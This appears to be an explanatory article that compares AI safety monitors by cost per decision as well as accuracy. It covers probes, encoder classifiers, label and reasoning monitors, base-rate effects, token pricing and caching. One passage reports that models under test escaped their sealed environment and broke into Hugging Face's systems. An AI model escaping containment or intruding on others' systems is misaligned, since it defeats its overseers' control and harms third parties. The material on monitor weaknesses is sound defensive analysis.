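# Comparing AI Safety Monitors by Cost per Decision as Well as Accuracy

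## What is a safety monitor, and why is accuracy not enough to choose one?

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and decides whether to flag them as unsafe. The system is usually a large language model, which writes text and can also run code, browse the web or send messages when a developer connects it to tools. A monitor may judge one user prompt, one reply, one tool call (the model's request to run a program or open a page) or a whole conversation. Each judgment counts as one decision. After a flag, the operator may have software block the reply or halt the task, or have a person read the conversation.

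Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the training sometimes fails, and monitors are meant to catch those failures. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such classifiers as a long-standing primary layer of defence for language models, including OpenAI's own. A monitor has to check every conversation, and a popular chatbot handles millions a day, nearly all of them harmless. Half a second of extra computing per decision adds up to a great deal at that scale, even if it is negligible in a laboratory test.

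### Four kinds of monitor, from cheapest to dearest

Language models process text as tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. A model can read all the tokens of a passage in one pass through its network, but it needs a new pass for each token it writes, so writing is slower than reading. On every pass, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, hold what the model has computed about the text so far.

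A probe works directly on those numbers. It is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a model that is already running, and in its simplest form it is a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that researchers first used probes to find out what information a frozen model holds and in which layer, and only later used them as monitors. Probes are appealing because the step that takes the most compute, passing the text through a large network, has already happened by the time the probe starts.

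Probes are surprisingly accurate for their size. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained them on synthetic conversations and tested them on real-world datasets. They reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as medium-sized language models on the same task. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen one that isn't high-stakes, and guessing gives 0.5. In a preliminary test in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes outperformed three much larger commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. Those models were small or inexpensive for their time, so the result doesn't show that probes outperform the strongest models of late 2026.

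The low price depends on an accounting choice, though. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared four probe designs with two text monitors and found that the probes offered competitive detection at a much lower marginal cost. It counted each text monitor's own pass over the conversation, but only the arithmetic for each probe, since the watched model had already produced the activations. That is fair for a company that runs the watched model itself. Someone who rents a model through another firm's interface usually gets no activations and would have to run a second model to obtain some, which would remove most of the saving. A probe is also fitted to the internal geometry of one version of a model, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines whether it stays reliable after a routine update. Any retraining is an added expense that the cost per decision leaves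 out.

Small encoder classifiers are next in price. An encoder is a language model that reads text without generating any. It processes the whole text in a single pass, interpreting each word using the words on both sides of it, and a final layer turns the result into a score for each category of harm. Because it works on text, it can monitor any model, including one whose internals are inaccessible. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, argue that judging safety is a comprehension task and that generating new tokens for it is wasted effort. The encoder in *GLiGuard* (2026) is 10 to 40 times smaller than the language models it was compared with, and scored within 1.4 points of the best of them on F1, a measure explained below. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) places such encoders in a practical middle tier, between narrow classifiers that look for one thing and large models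 that generate text.

The third kind of monitor is a language model that answers with a label. It reads the conversation and a set of instructions, often including a list of forbidden categories, and writes a word or two, such as "unsafe" and the name of a category. Some developers fine-tune a model to do this, as Meta did with Llama Guard. Others prompt a general-purpose model. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares two common approaches, prompting and probes. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports times for a range of language-model monitors. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a network), wrote 3.1 tokens per decision on average and took 29 milliseconds. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a model of the same size, wrote 12.5 tokens and took 64 milliseconds.

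A reasoning monitor is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the same comparison, GuardReasoner, which also has 8 billion parameters, wrote 285 tokens and took 792 milliseconds per decision, more than twelve times as long as Qwen3Guard and 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3.

A reasoning monitor mainly offers the operator flexibility. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, takes a written policy and the content to judge under it, and returns a conclusion along with its reasoning. The developer can change the policy by editing the document, whereas a conventional classifier has to be retrained because it learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy behind them. A reviewer can also read the monitor's reasoning afterwards to see how it arrived at a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b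 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning models need too much time and computing to run easily on all of a platform's content.

An operator can use more than one kind of monitor. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first filter and pass doubtful cases to a language model.

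### How to count a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and 0.1% of them, the base rate, are harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful conversations and 999,000 safe ones. A monitor that never flags anything is worthless because it misses all 1,000 harmful conversations, yet its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are correct, is 99.9%.

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the monitor flags a conversation. At the chosen threshold, a monitor might flag 80% of the harmful conversations (its recall) and 1% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate).

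| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

This monitor finds 800 harmful conversations that the other one missed, but its accuracy is lower, at 98.98%. Accuracy counts every conversation equally, and safe conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the figure mostly reflects how rarely the monitor flags safe conversations.

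Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 800 out of 10,790, or about 7%. Anyone who reviews the flags will find thirteen false alarms in every fourteen. The monitor need not be a bad one for this to happen. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

and with a base rate of 10% in place of 0.1%, the same monitor at the same threshold has a precision of 90%. The rarity of harm does the damage. The flag rate, here 1.08% of all conversations, sets how much reading the reviewers have to do.

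Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harm through. A monitor's recall and false-positive rate at a given threshold are called an operating point, and a single monitor has many. If a higher threshold brings the monitor in the example down to 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 600 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 999, and its precision rises to 38%. That is 200 fewer catches and 8,991 fewer false alarms than before. Whether this is better depends on how bad a miss is and how much a review costs, neither of which is a property of the monitor.

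Most published comparisons use F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R). F1 is high only when both are high, so a monitor that never flags anything scores zero, even though its accuracy in the example is 99.9%. One problem with F1 is that it depends on the base rate, as precision does. At the original threshold, the monitor in the example has an F1 of 0.14 on live traffic. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe conversations, it would raise 10 false alarms instead of 9,990 and score 0.88. Public test sets tend to contain a far larger share of harmful items than real traffic does, so a benchmark F1 is a poor guide to how many false alarms a deployed monitor will raise. Recall and false-positive rate are better guides to performance in deployment, provided that the harmful and safe items in the test resemble those in use.

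F1 also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, though a harmful reply that gets through usually does more harm than a needless flag. Jeon and colleagues therefore report the rate of missed harmful items separately.

The choice of operating point can matter more than the choice of monitor. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, and whoever runs it must decide whether to count that label as safe or unsafe. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 76.5 out of 100 on users' requests when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 83.7 when it counted as safe. On models' responses, "unsafe" gave the higher score, 81.3 against 79.1. The monitor took 64 milliseconds in either case. Averaged over three tasks (the third was recognising refusals), Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 with "controversial" as unsafe and 84.5 with it as safe.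 GuardReasoner, which generated 285 tokens of output and took twelve times as long, averaged 84.0, so it was more accurate than Qwen3Guard under the first setting and less accurate under the second.

Larger models do not reliably score higher either. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user queries, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter reasoning monitor had an F1 of 79.3, and the 20-billion-parameter version had 79.9. The largest model in the *GLiGuard* comparison, Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, did substantially worse than several smaller ones.

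Gaps of about a point are suspect because people and models disagree about what is harmful. Jeon and colleagues had seven automated judges label about 563,000 pairs of prompts and replies. The judges' agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. Tests also measure accuracy differently. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's public moderation set, and 46.3% on an internal measure of accuracy that gave credit only when the model judged an item correctly under several policies at once.

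### What monitoring takes in computing

OpenAI has published two figures for the resources it devotes to this work, each a share of a different total. In October 2025 it wrote that in some recent launches the fraction of "total compute devoted to safety reasoning" had gone as high as 16%. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, does this reasoning. It checks the outputs of products such as ChatGPT Agent and the video generator Sora 2. OpenAI explained that it often starts a launch with stricter policies and relatively heavy use of the tool, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are.

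The second figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models under test for hacking skills had escaped their sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as distinct from updating its weights, so the monitors use about 20 units of computing for every 100 that a monitored model uses to produce its output. OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations when these involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that was then unreleased, it required monitoring for all use with tools. OpenAI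 did not state how much of its total computing these categories cover, so the 20% can't be read as a share of that total. It added that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

The two figures are similar when both are expressed as a share of the total, since adding 20 units to 100 makes those 20 units about 17% of the combined amount. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because one figure describes peak spending on product launches and the other is an estimate for training and testing inside the company. Both sums are large, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the new monitoring.

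The 20% is also an average over monitors with very different costs. Probes run on every token the watched model writes and pass suspicious activity to more expensive automated investigators. By October the system had four automated layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

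An investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, shows how expensive monitoring can get. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from their own message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to read this material and spent roughly $400,000 on it, which is at most about $300 per transcript. This was a one-off investigation, and no operator could give every conversation such attention. Many monitors fall between a probe, which needs only a few multiplications, and a $300 reading, and each has its own operating points. Anyone choosing among them needs to know which gives the best protection for the money available.

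## What does one decision cost, and how should it be measured?

The cost of a language-model monitor depends mostly on how much text it reads and writes. Model providers charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of a query as input tokens times the input price plus output tokens times the output price. Reasoning counts as output, even when the provider hides it from the customer.

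Monitors need a longer formula because they may go over the same conversation many times. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give one that depends on which part of the conversation the monitor sees, how often it runs, and how many samples it takes per score. A sample is one complete answer. Language models answer with some randomness, so an average over several samples is steadier than a single score. Their formula is

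cost = p_in × (tokens read, summed over all runs) + p_out × s × (tokens written per sample, summed over all runs)

where p_in and p_out are the prices of one input token and one output token, and s is the number of samples. Providers charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored, known as cached input. With cached input as a separate term, and with averages per call in place of sums, the formula becomes

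cost per decision = k × (p_in·I + p_cache·H + s·p_out·O)

Here k is the number of model calls per item, and I, H and O are the numbers of new input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens per call. The formula leaves out human review and missed harm.

A monitor can make more than one call per decision. One design that Pramod and colleagues tested makes two calls for every message from the AI system, the first to pick out relevant quotations and the second to score them. Taking more samples multiplies only the output, because a server can read a text once and write several answers to it. Pramod and colleagues took five samples from the models they ran themselves, but only one from each of two commercial models, whose provider returns a single answer per request. To get five samples from such a provider, an operator would have to send the text five times and pay for reading it each time,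 at best at the cached price.

### Re-reading and caching

Take a conversation of 50 messages, each 400 tokens long. A monitor that judges each message on its own reads 20,000 tokens in all. A monitor that re-reads the whole history after every message reads 400 tokens on its first run, 800 on its second and 20,000 on its last:

400 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 400 × 1,275 = 510,000 tokens

That is 25.5 times as much. With N messages of equal length, the factor is (N + 1)/2, so the total grows with the square of the conversation's length. Conversations in the main part of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark average about 29 messages, which gives a factor of 15. For an agent that works through 500 messages, the factor would be about 250.

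Some harm becomes visible only across several steps, so the monitor sometimes has to re-read earlier messages. Running it less often reduces the re-reading. If every second message comes from the AI system and the monitor runs only after those, it reads 260,000 tokens. A single reading at the end takes 20,000 tokens, but by then any harm has already happened.

Caching helps more. The provider keeps the results of processing a text, and a later request that begins with the same text can start from there. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model meant for jobs such as classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Storing text for five minutes costs $0.125 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.01. In the example, the monitor stores 20,000 tokens and reads back 490,000, so the input for one conversation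 costs

20,000 × $0.125/million + 490,000 × $0.01/million = $0.0025 + $0.0049 = $0.0074

The same calculation for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic recommends for demanding reasoning, uses prices per million tokens of $8 for ordinary input, $10 for storing input and $0.20 for reading it back.

| Input cost per 1,000 conversations | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each message read once | $2.00 | $160 |
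| Full history re-read, no caching | $51.00 | $4,080 |
| Full history re-read, with caching | $7.40 | $298 |

Caching cuts the cost of re-reading by a factor of nearly 7 on Haiku and nearly 14 on Fable, which has the steeper discount. Re-reading still costs more than reading once, though less than twice as much on Fable.

The caching discount is lost if an agent spends ten minutes running a program between two messages, because a five-minute cache will have expired. Storing the text for an hour instead costs twice the ordinary input price, which raises the Haiku figure to $8.90. Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much for any request over 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit.

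The monitor's instructions also add to the input. Sending a 1,000-token policy with each of 50 calls adds 50,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the conversation itself. On Haiku, that adds $5 per 1,000 conversations without caching, which would raise the cost of the monitor that reads each message once from $2 to $7. With caching, the policy adds about 50 cents.

### Why token prices are a poor guide to cost

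Output is usually a small share of a monitor's tokens but a large share of its cost. If the re-reading monitor on Haiku writes 200 tokens per call, output is 2% of its tokens and 40% of its cost ($5.00 of $12.40 per 1,000 conversations). At 2,000 tokens per call, output is 87% of the cost.

Real workloads vary in the same way. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured coding agents, which also re-read long histories, at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the spending, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the spending. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) covered a range of benchmarks and found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs that used it. *Switchcraft* (2026) studied choosing tools for an agent, a task with short answers, and found that input was 58% to 86% of the cost for most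 models. The cost breakdown for a monitor that answers with a label should resemble the one in *Switchcraft*, while that for a monitor that reasons at length should be closer to the one in *The Reasoning Tax*.

How much a monitor writes depends heavily on its prompt. Pramod and colleagues compared four pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked the monitor to reason step by step. Asking for this reasoning multiplied output by 49 to 80 on Google's Gemma 4, where they had counts, and by 38 to 113 on Alibaba's Qwen3.6. In the most extreme pair, Qwen3.6 went from 156 tokens per conversation to 17,577. At Haiku's output price, the longer output would cost $8.79 per 1,000 conversations, more than all the cached re-reading in the example. Another prompt asked for a structured list of hypotheses instead of step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen3.6 wrote about 52,600 tokens in response.

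Chen and colleagues tested how often a model with a lower list price costs more to use. They ran eight reasoning models on nine tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming, and compared every pair of models on every task. The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more over all the tasks because it used far more reasoning tokens. When the researchers left reasoning tokens out of the calculation, the number of such reversals fell by 70%. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that a later version of the study put the share at about one in three of 336 comparisons. None of the tasks was safety monitoring, so the rate among monitors could be quite different.

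The same text can cost different amounts on two models with the same input price, because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In *Switchcraft*, Qwen-3.5-9B had the same input price as GPT-5-nano and a lower output price, but cost 29% more per query. Its tokenizer produced about twice as many input tokens from the same queries, and the model also wrote more. The only safe way to compare costs is to run both monitors on the same items and multiply each one's token counts by its prices.

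### Money, arithmetic and time

Researchers measure cost in money, FLOPs, and latency. FLOPs are the floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) that a model performs, and latency is the time from request to verdict. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard estimate that a model with N parameters needs 2N operations for each token it writes. Reading a token takes about as many.

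These units can rank the same monitors in opposite orders. The output counts and times in this table come from Liu and colleagues. The arithmetic follows from the 2N rule and assumes each item, with its instructions, is 500 tokens long.

| Monitor | Parameters | Output tokens | Trillion operations | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 0.6 billion | 12.4 | 0.6 | 33 |
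| GuardReasoner, smallest version | 1 billion | 279 | 1.6 | 425 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 3.1 | 8.0 | 29 |
| GuardReasoner, largest version | 8 billion | 285 | 12.6 | 792 |

Llama Guard 3 is the fastest of the four, though it does 13 times as much arithmetic as the small Qwen3Guard. The small GuardReasoner does a fifth of Llama Guard 3's arithmetic but takes nearly 15 times as long, because a model needs a separate pass for each token it writes. On those passes the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, leaving much of its capacity for arithmetic unused.

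The size of the gap between two monitors also depends on the unit. The large GuardReasoner writes 92 times as many tokens as Llama Guard 3 and takes 27 times as long, but does only 1.6 times the arithmetic, because both read the 500 input tokens. If output costs five times as much as input, as it does at Anthropic, GuardReasoner costs 3.7 times as much. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports that its own monitor, which reasons in internal numbers instead of words, used 22.4 times fewer tokens than GuardReasoner and ran 12.9 times faster.

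A buyer also cannot work out a model's price from how much computation it does. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the prices that hosting firms charge for openly available models with the models' sizes. Total parameter count is a poor measure of computation because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. But even models with similar numbers of these active parameters had different prices. Where prices were close, speed still varied widely between hosts.

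An operator who runs a monitor on its own machines has no price per token and must calculate one. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) did so by measuring how many tokens per second a chip could read and write, then multiplying the time taken by the rental price, which was $3.49 an hour for an Nvidia H200 in July 2026. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a reasoning monitor took 0.664 seconds per item on one chip, and a monitor without reasoning took 0.067 seconds. At $3.49 an hour, a million decisions would cost about $640 and $65 respectively. These figures assume that the chip is always busy, and both double if it is idle half the time. For small open models, including monitors built on them, *AgentDoG2* (2026) used the rate that hosting firms charge for the underlying model. This method is simpler and easier to check, but it ignores how efficiently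 a particular operator runs its machines.

The most useful unit depends on the monitor's job. A company with its own chips may care most about monitoring as a share of total computing, which is how OpenAI reported its 20% figure. Latency matters when a reply has to wait for the monitor's verdict, and providers charge more for speed. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 at half price to customers who can wait for a batch of results, and at double price in a mode that writes up to 2.5 times faster. The same model's tokens can therefore cost four times as much for a monitor that must answer quickly as for one that reviews conversations later.

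### Estimating a cost that varies from item to item

A reasoning monitor's cost per decision varies because it writes more on some items than on others, and an average can hide much of that variation. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the lengths of 1,000 pieces of safety reasoning. The mean was 205 tokens, the median was 203, and the 99th percentile was 332, only about 1.6 times the mean. However, a teacher model wrote these texts as training material, and the output of a monitor in use may vary much more in length.

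Reasoning length on other tasks usually has a long tail. *SHAPE* (2026) found on three sets of mathematics problems that most solutions were fairly short and a few were very long. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) found the same pattern in language model output more generally and described the tail as heavy, meaning extreme lengths are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

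Moon measured how this affects the bill. He gave several commercial models the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and recorded the cost of each call.

| Cost per call, in cents | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 24.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 72.7 | 198.9 |

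One call accounted for 31% of Moon's spending on Fable 5 in this test. Moderating a chat message is easier than solving a competition problem, so a monitor's costs may well have a shorter tail, but the choice of statistic matters whenever a few calls cost far more than the rest.

A budget should use the mean cost per decision, because total spending is the mean times the number of decisions. At the median cost, a million Fable calls would be budgeted at $105,000, but the bill would be about $216,000. For delay, a high percentile is more useful, because quick verdicts for other users don't help someone whose own verdict is slow. On the first 20 problems, Fable's median response time was 17.8 seconds and its 95th percentile was 226 seconds. A monitor that held back replies for that long would be unusable for one user in twenty.

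High percentiles need a lot of data, so Moon decided in advance not to report a 99th percentile from fewer than 100 items. A limit on output length can also hide the tail of the distribution. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), the median response was around 5,000 tokens, and the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles were all 16,384, the maximum length set for the test. A mean measured under such a limit underestimates how much the model would write without it.

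When costs are skewed, a bootstrap is a reasonable way to estimate how far off the measured mean may be. Moon's version draws 30 problems at random from the 30 in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the mean cost of that draw, repeats the procedure 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. For Fable 5, the interval runs from 11 to 37 cents around a mean of 21.6, so 30 problems determine the cost only to within a factor of about three. A bootstrap also can't account for costs that don't appear in the sample. If one problem in a thousand is extremely expensive, a sample of 30 will almost certainly miss it.

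Repeated calls on the same item should not be counted as separate items. Moon ran Sonnet 5 five times on each problem, and whenever he drew a problem he kept all five of its calls together, because the 150 calls covered only 30 separate problems. Repeated calls are still useful because they show how much cost varies. On one problem, the cost of five identical requests ranged from less than a tenth of a cent to 39 cents. The cheap calls gave wrong answers and the expensive one was right. Chen and colleagues also found that the amount of reasoning on a single query varied by a factor of up to 9.7 between runs.

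The best way to compare two monitors' costs is to run both on the same items and average the differences. Moon tested Sonnet 5 with a request for high reasoning effort and with no effort setting. The mean costs were 8.0 and 7.0 cents, with intervals of 5.1 to 11.6 and 4.4 to 10.1 cents, which overlap almost completely. The intervals are wide mostly because the problems vary in difficulty, and a hard one is expensive under either setting. Subtracting the two costs for each problem removes this shared variation, and the interval for the mean difference is 0.2 to 2.0 cents, which excludes zero. Pairing doesn't remove every source of error, however. According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5 uses high effort by default, so the two requests should have been equivalent. The high-effort request always came first in the queue, and Moon couldn't rule out that the order or a temporary condition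 of the service had affected the costs, so a random order would have been better.

The total should also include failed calls. Moon counted every paid call, including wrong answers and calls that returned no answer. With monitors, failures can easily go unnoticed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gave three reasoning models an allowance of 16 tokens per verdict. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because the hidden reasoning used up the allowance, and the software recorded a default score for each empty reply. Pramod and colleagues gave any answer their software couldn't read a score of 1, the safest on their scale. Under a rule like that, a monitor that breaks down can look cheap while its scores look reassuring. A fair comparison reports the share of calls that fail and, if the operator would retry them, includes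 the cost of the retries. If the failure rate f is the same on every attempt, each verdict takes 1/(1 − f) calls on average. Often the rate won't be the same, because an item that needed too much reasoning the first time will probably need too much again.

Finally, studies should date any cost they report in money. When Chen and colleagues made their comparison in March 2026, a million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $6.00 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The same number of tokens cost $0.60 on Haiku 5.5. Token counts stay useful longer than prices, and readers can recalculate the cost later if a study publishes both.

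### Correcting for the base rate

An average cost also depends on which items went into it. If a monitor costs c_u on an average unsafe item and c_s on an average safe one, and π is the base rate, then

mean cost = π·c_u + (1 − π)·c_s

Suppose a reasoning monitor writes 900 tokens on unsafe items and 200 on safe ones. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful it averages 550 tokens. On live traffic with a base rate of 0.1% it averages

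0.001 × 900 + 0.999 × 200 = 200.7 tokens

so the benchmark overstates the output per decision by a factor of 2.7.

The correction can change which monitor is cheaper. Suppose a second monitor writes 400 tokens on every item at the same price per token. It looks cheaper on the benchmark, where the first averages 550 tokens, but in use it writes twice as much as the first. The two cost the same when about 29% of items are harmful, a far higher share than a public chatbot is likely to see. Benchmarks with many harmful items therefore overstate the running cost of monitors that save their long reasoning for suspicious cases, as an operator would want.

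The size of the cost difference between safe and unsafe items in practice isn't well established. Leong found that OpenAI's o3 needed an allowance of 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on harmless prompts and 117 tokens on harmful ones, 2.5 times as many. But the harmful prompts also differed in length and ended in strings of machine-generated text, and Leong didn't separate these effects or repeat the test on other models. Unsafe items may also be longer. In Pramod and colleagues' main set, harmful conversations averaged 30.4 messages and harmless ones 27.6. If the messages are equally long, a harmful conversation costs about a fifth more to check with a monitor that re-reads the full history.

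Cost per decision also depends on the mix of items within each class. *OckBench* (2025) found that models generally write more on harder problems. Test sets often include harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones, to test for false alarms, while most real traffic is plainly harmless. A monitor may therefore cost more to run on a benchmark's safe items than on real safe traffic, and putting the true base rate into the formula won't correct for that.

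Cost is easier to measure on live traffic than accuracy is. Measuring recall requires knowing which items are harmful, and a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten harmful ones at a base rate of 0.1%, so a benchmark is still necessary. To measure cost, an operator can run the monitor on that sample and average the bills without labelling anything. Safe items account for nearly all of that average. If the monitor in the example wrote 1,800 tokens on unsafe items instead of 900, its average would rise only from 200.7 to 201.6, whereas writing 10% more on safe items would add 20 tokens. Safe items also almost entirely determine the 99th percentile of delay, since only one item in a thousand is harmful. The operator's own traffic therefore gives a better estimate of cost than a benchmark does.

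## Does a monitor that reasons longer make better decisions?

Pramod and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step can multiply its output by 50 or more, so the reasoning is worth its price only if it improves the verdicts. Testing the same model with different amounts of reasoning is a better way to find out than comparing products, because a reasoning monitor usually also differs from other products in size, training data and underlying model.

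### Recall when false alarms must be rare

In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran the same models in two modes. In one, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving the label "Safe" or "Unsafe". In the other, it went straight to the label. Each item's score was the probability the model gave to "Unsafe" rather than "Safe" when it reached the label. These scores let the researchers set the threshold so that a monitor flagged only 1% of safe items, then measure how many harmful items it still caught.

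They tested eight models as released and a Llama 3 8B model they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's training data. The table gives the fine-tuned model's averages over nine public test sets.

| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
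| Recall at 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

If 1,000 of a service's million conversations are harmful, a 1% false-positive rate means 9,990 false alarms, with or without reasoning. At that rate, the model would catch 138 of the harmful conversations with reasoning and 400 without it.

The model was more accurate with reasoning, but at a threshold that few operators could use. With reasoning, it flagged 15.3% of safe items at the default setting, which would be about 153,000 false alarms per million conversations. The accuracy gain may also have less to do with reasoning than it seems, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was higher without reasoning. On OpenAI's moderation set, the model without reasoning had an accuracy of 66.6%, against 81.4% with it, but an AUROC of 0.950 against 0.921. It ranked the items better without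 reasoning, but the default threshold was badly placed. An operator can move the threshold at no cost, but doing so can't fix a poor ranking.

Results for the eight models without fine-tuning were similar. Reasoning raised accuracy on the safety sets for six of them, by 11 points for the smallest model and by 0.2 to 2.5 points for the other five. It lowered accuracy for Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell for all eight. The smallest drop was from 32.6% to 30.4%, for Qwen2.5-14B, and the largest was from 39.8% to 16.1%, for K2-Think, a reasoning model. Recall for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, fell almost as much, from 31.7% to 8.1%.

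### How reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

A model that answers directly can show uncertainty only in the probabilities it assigns to labels. For example, it might give "Unsafe" a probability of 0.6 for an ambiguous item. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model gave many items scores between 0.3 and 0.7, including many that it got wrong.

A model that reasons first usually ends up with a passage favouring one verdict. That passage nearly determines the label that follows, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Chegini and colleagues traced this by stopping the reasoning after each token and recording the probability that the query was unsafe. For one harmless query from ToxicChat, it rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged across all the false alarms, it rose steadily towards certainty.

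Extreme scores do harm because wrong verdicts end up at the top of the scale, mixed in with the right ones. A threshold of 0.99 then removes few of the false alarms, and a higher threshold removes correct flags too. If the order of the items stayed the same, extreme scores would not affect recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which depends only on the order.

At its default threshold, the fine-tuned model flagged 76.9% of unsafe items and 15.3% of safe ones. Reaching a false-positive rate of 1% requires raising the threshold until only about one in fifteen of those false alarms remains. If the scores did not separate correct flags from false alarms at all, only about one in fifteen correct flags would remain too, and recall would be about 5%. Measured recall at that false-positive rate was 13.8%, so the scores still separated the two, but only weakly.

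One remedy is to score each item both with and without reasoning, then average the two scores. Suppose two items both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.8 and 0.3 without it. Their averages are 0.895 and 0.645, so a threshold can separate them again. Chegini and colleagues got their best result with averaging on a different task, checking whether an answer is faithful to a source document. On a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average.

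On safety data the average was less useful. For the five models with published results, its recall at 1% ranged from 3.1 points below the figure without reasoning to 1.3 points above. Its accuracy at the default threshold was about the same as that of the better mode, or slightly higher. But the operator has to pay for both the reasoning and a second, short call. That is expensive if false alarms have to be rare, because the short call alone gives roughly the same recall.

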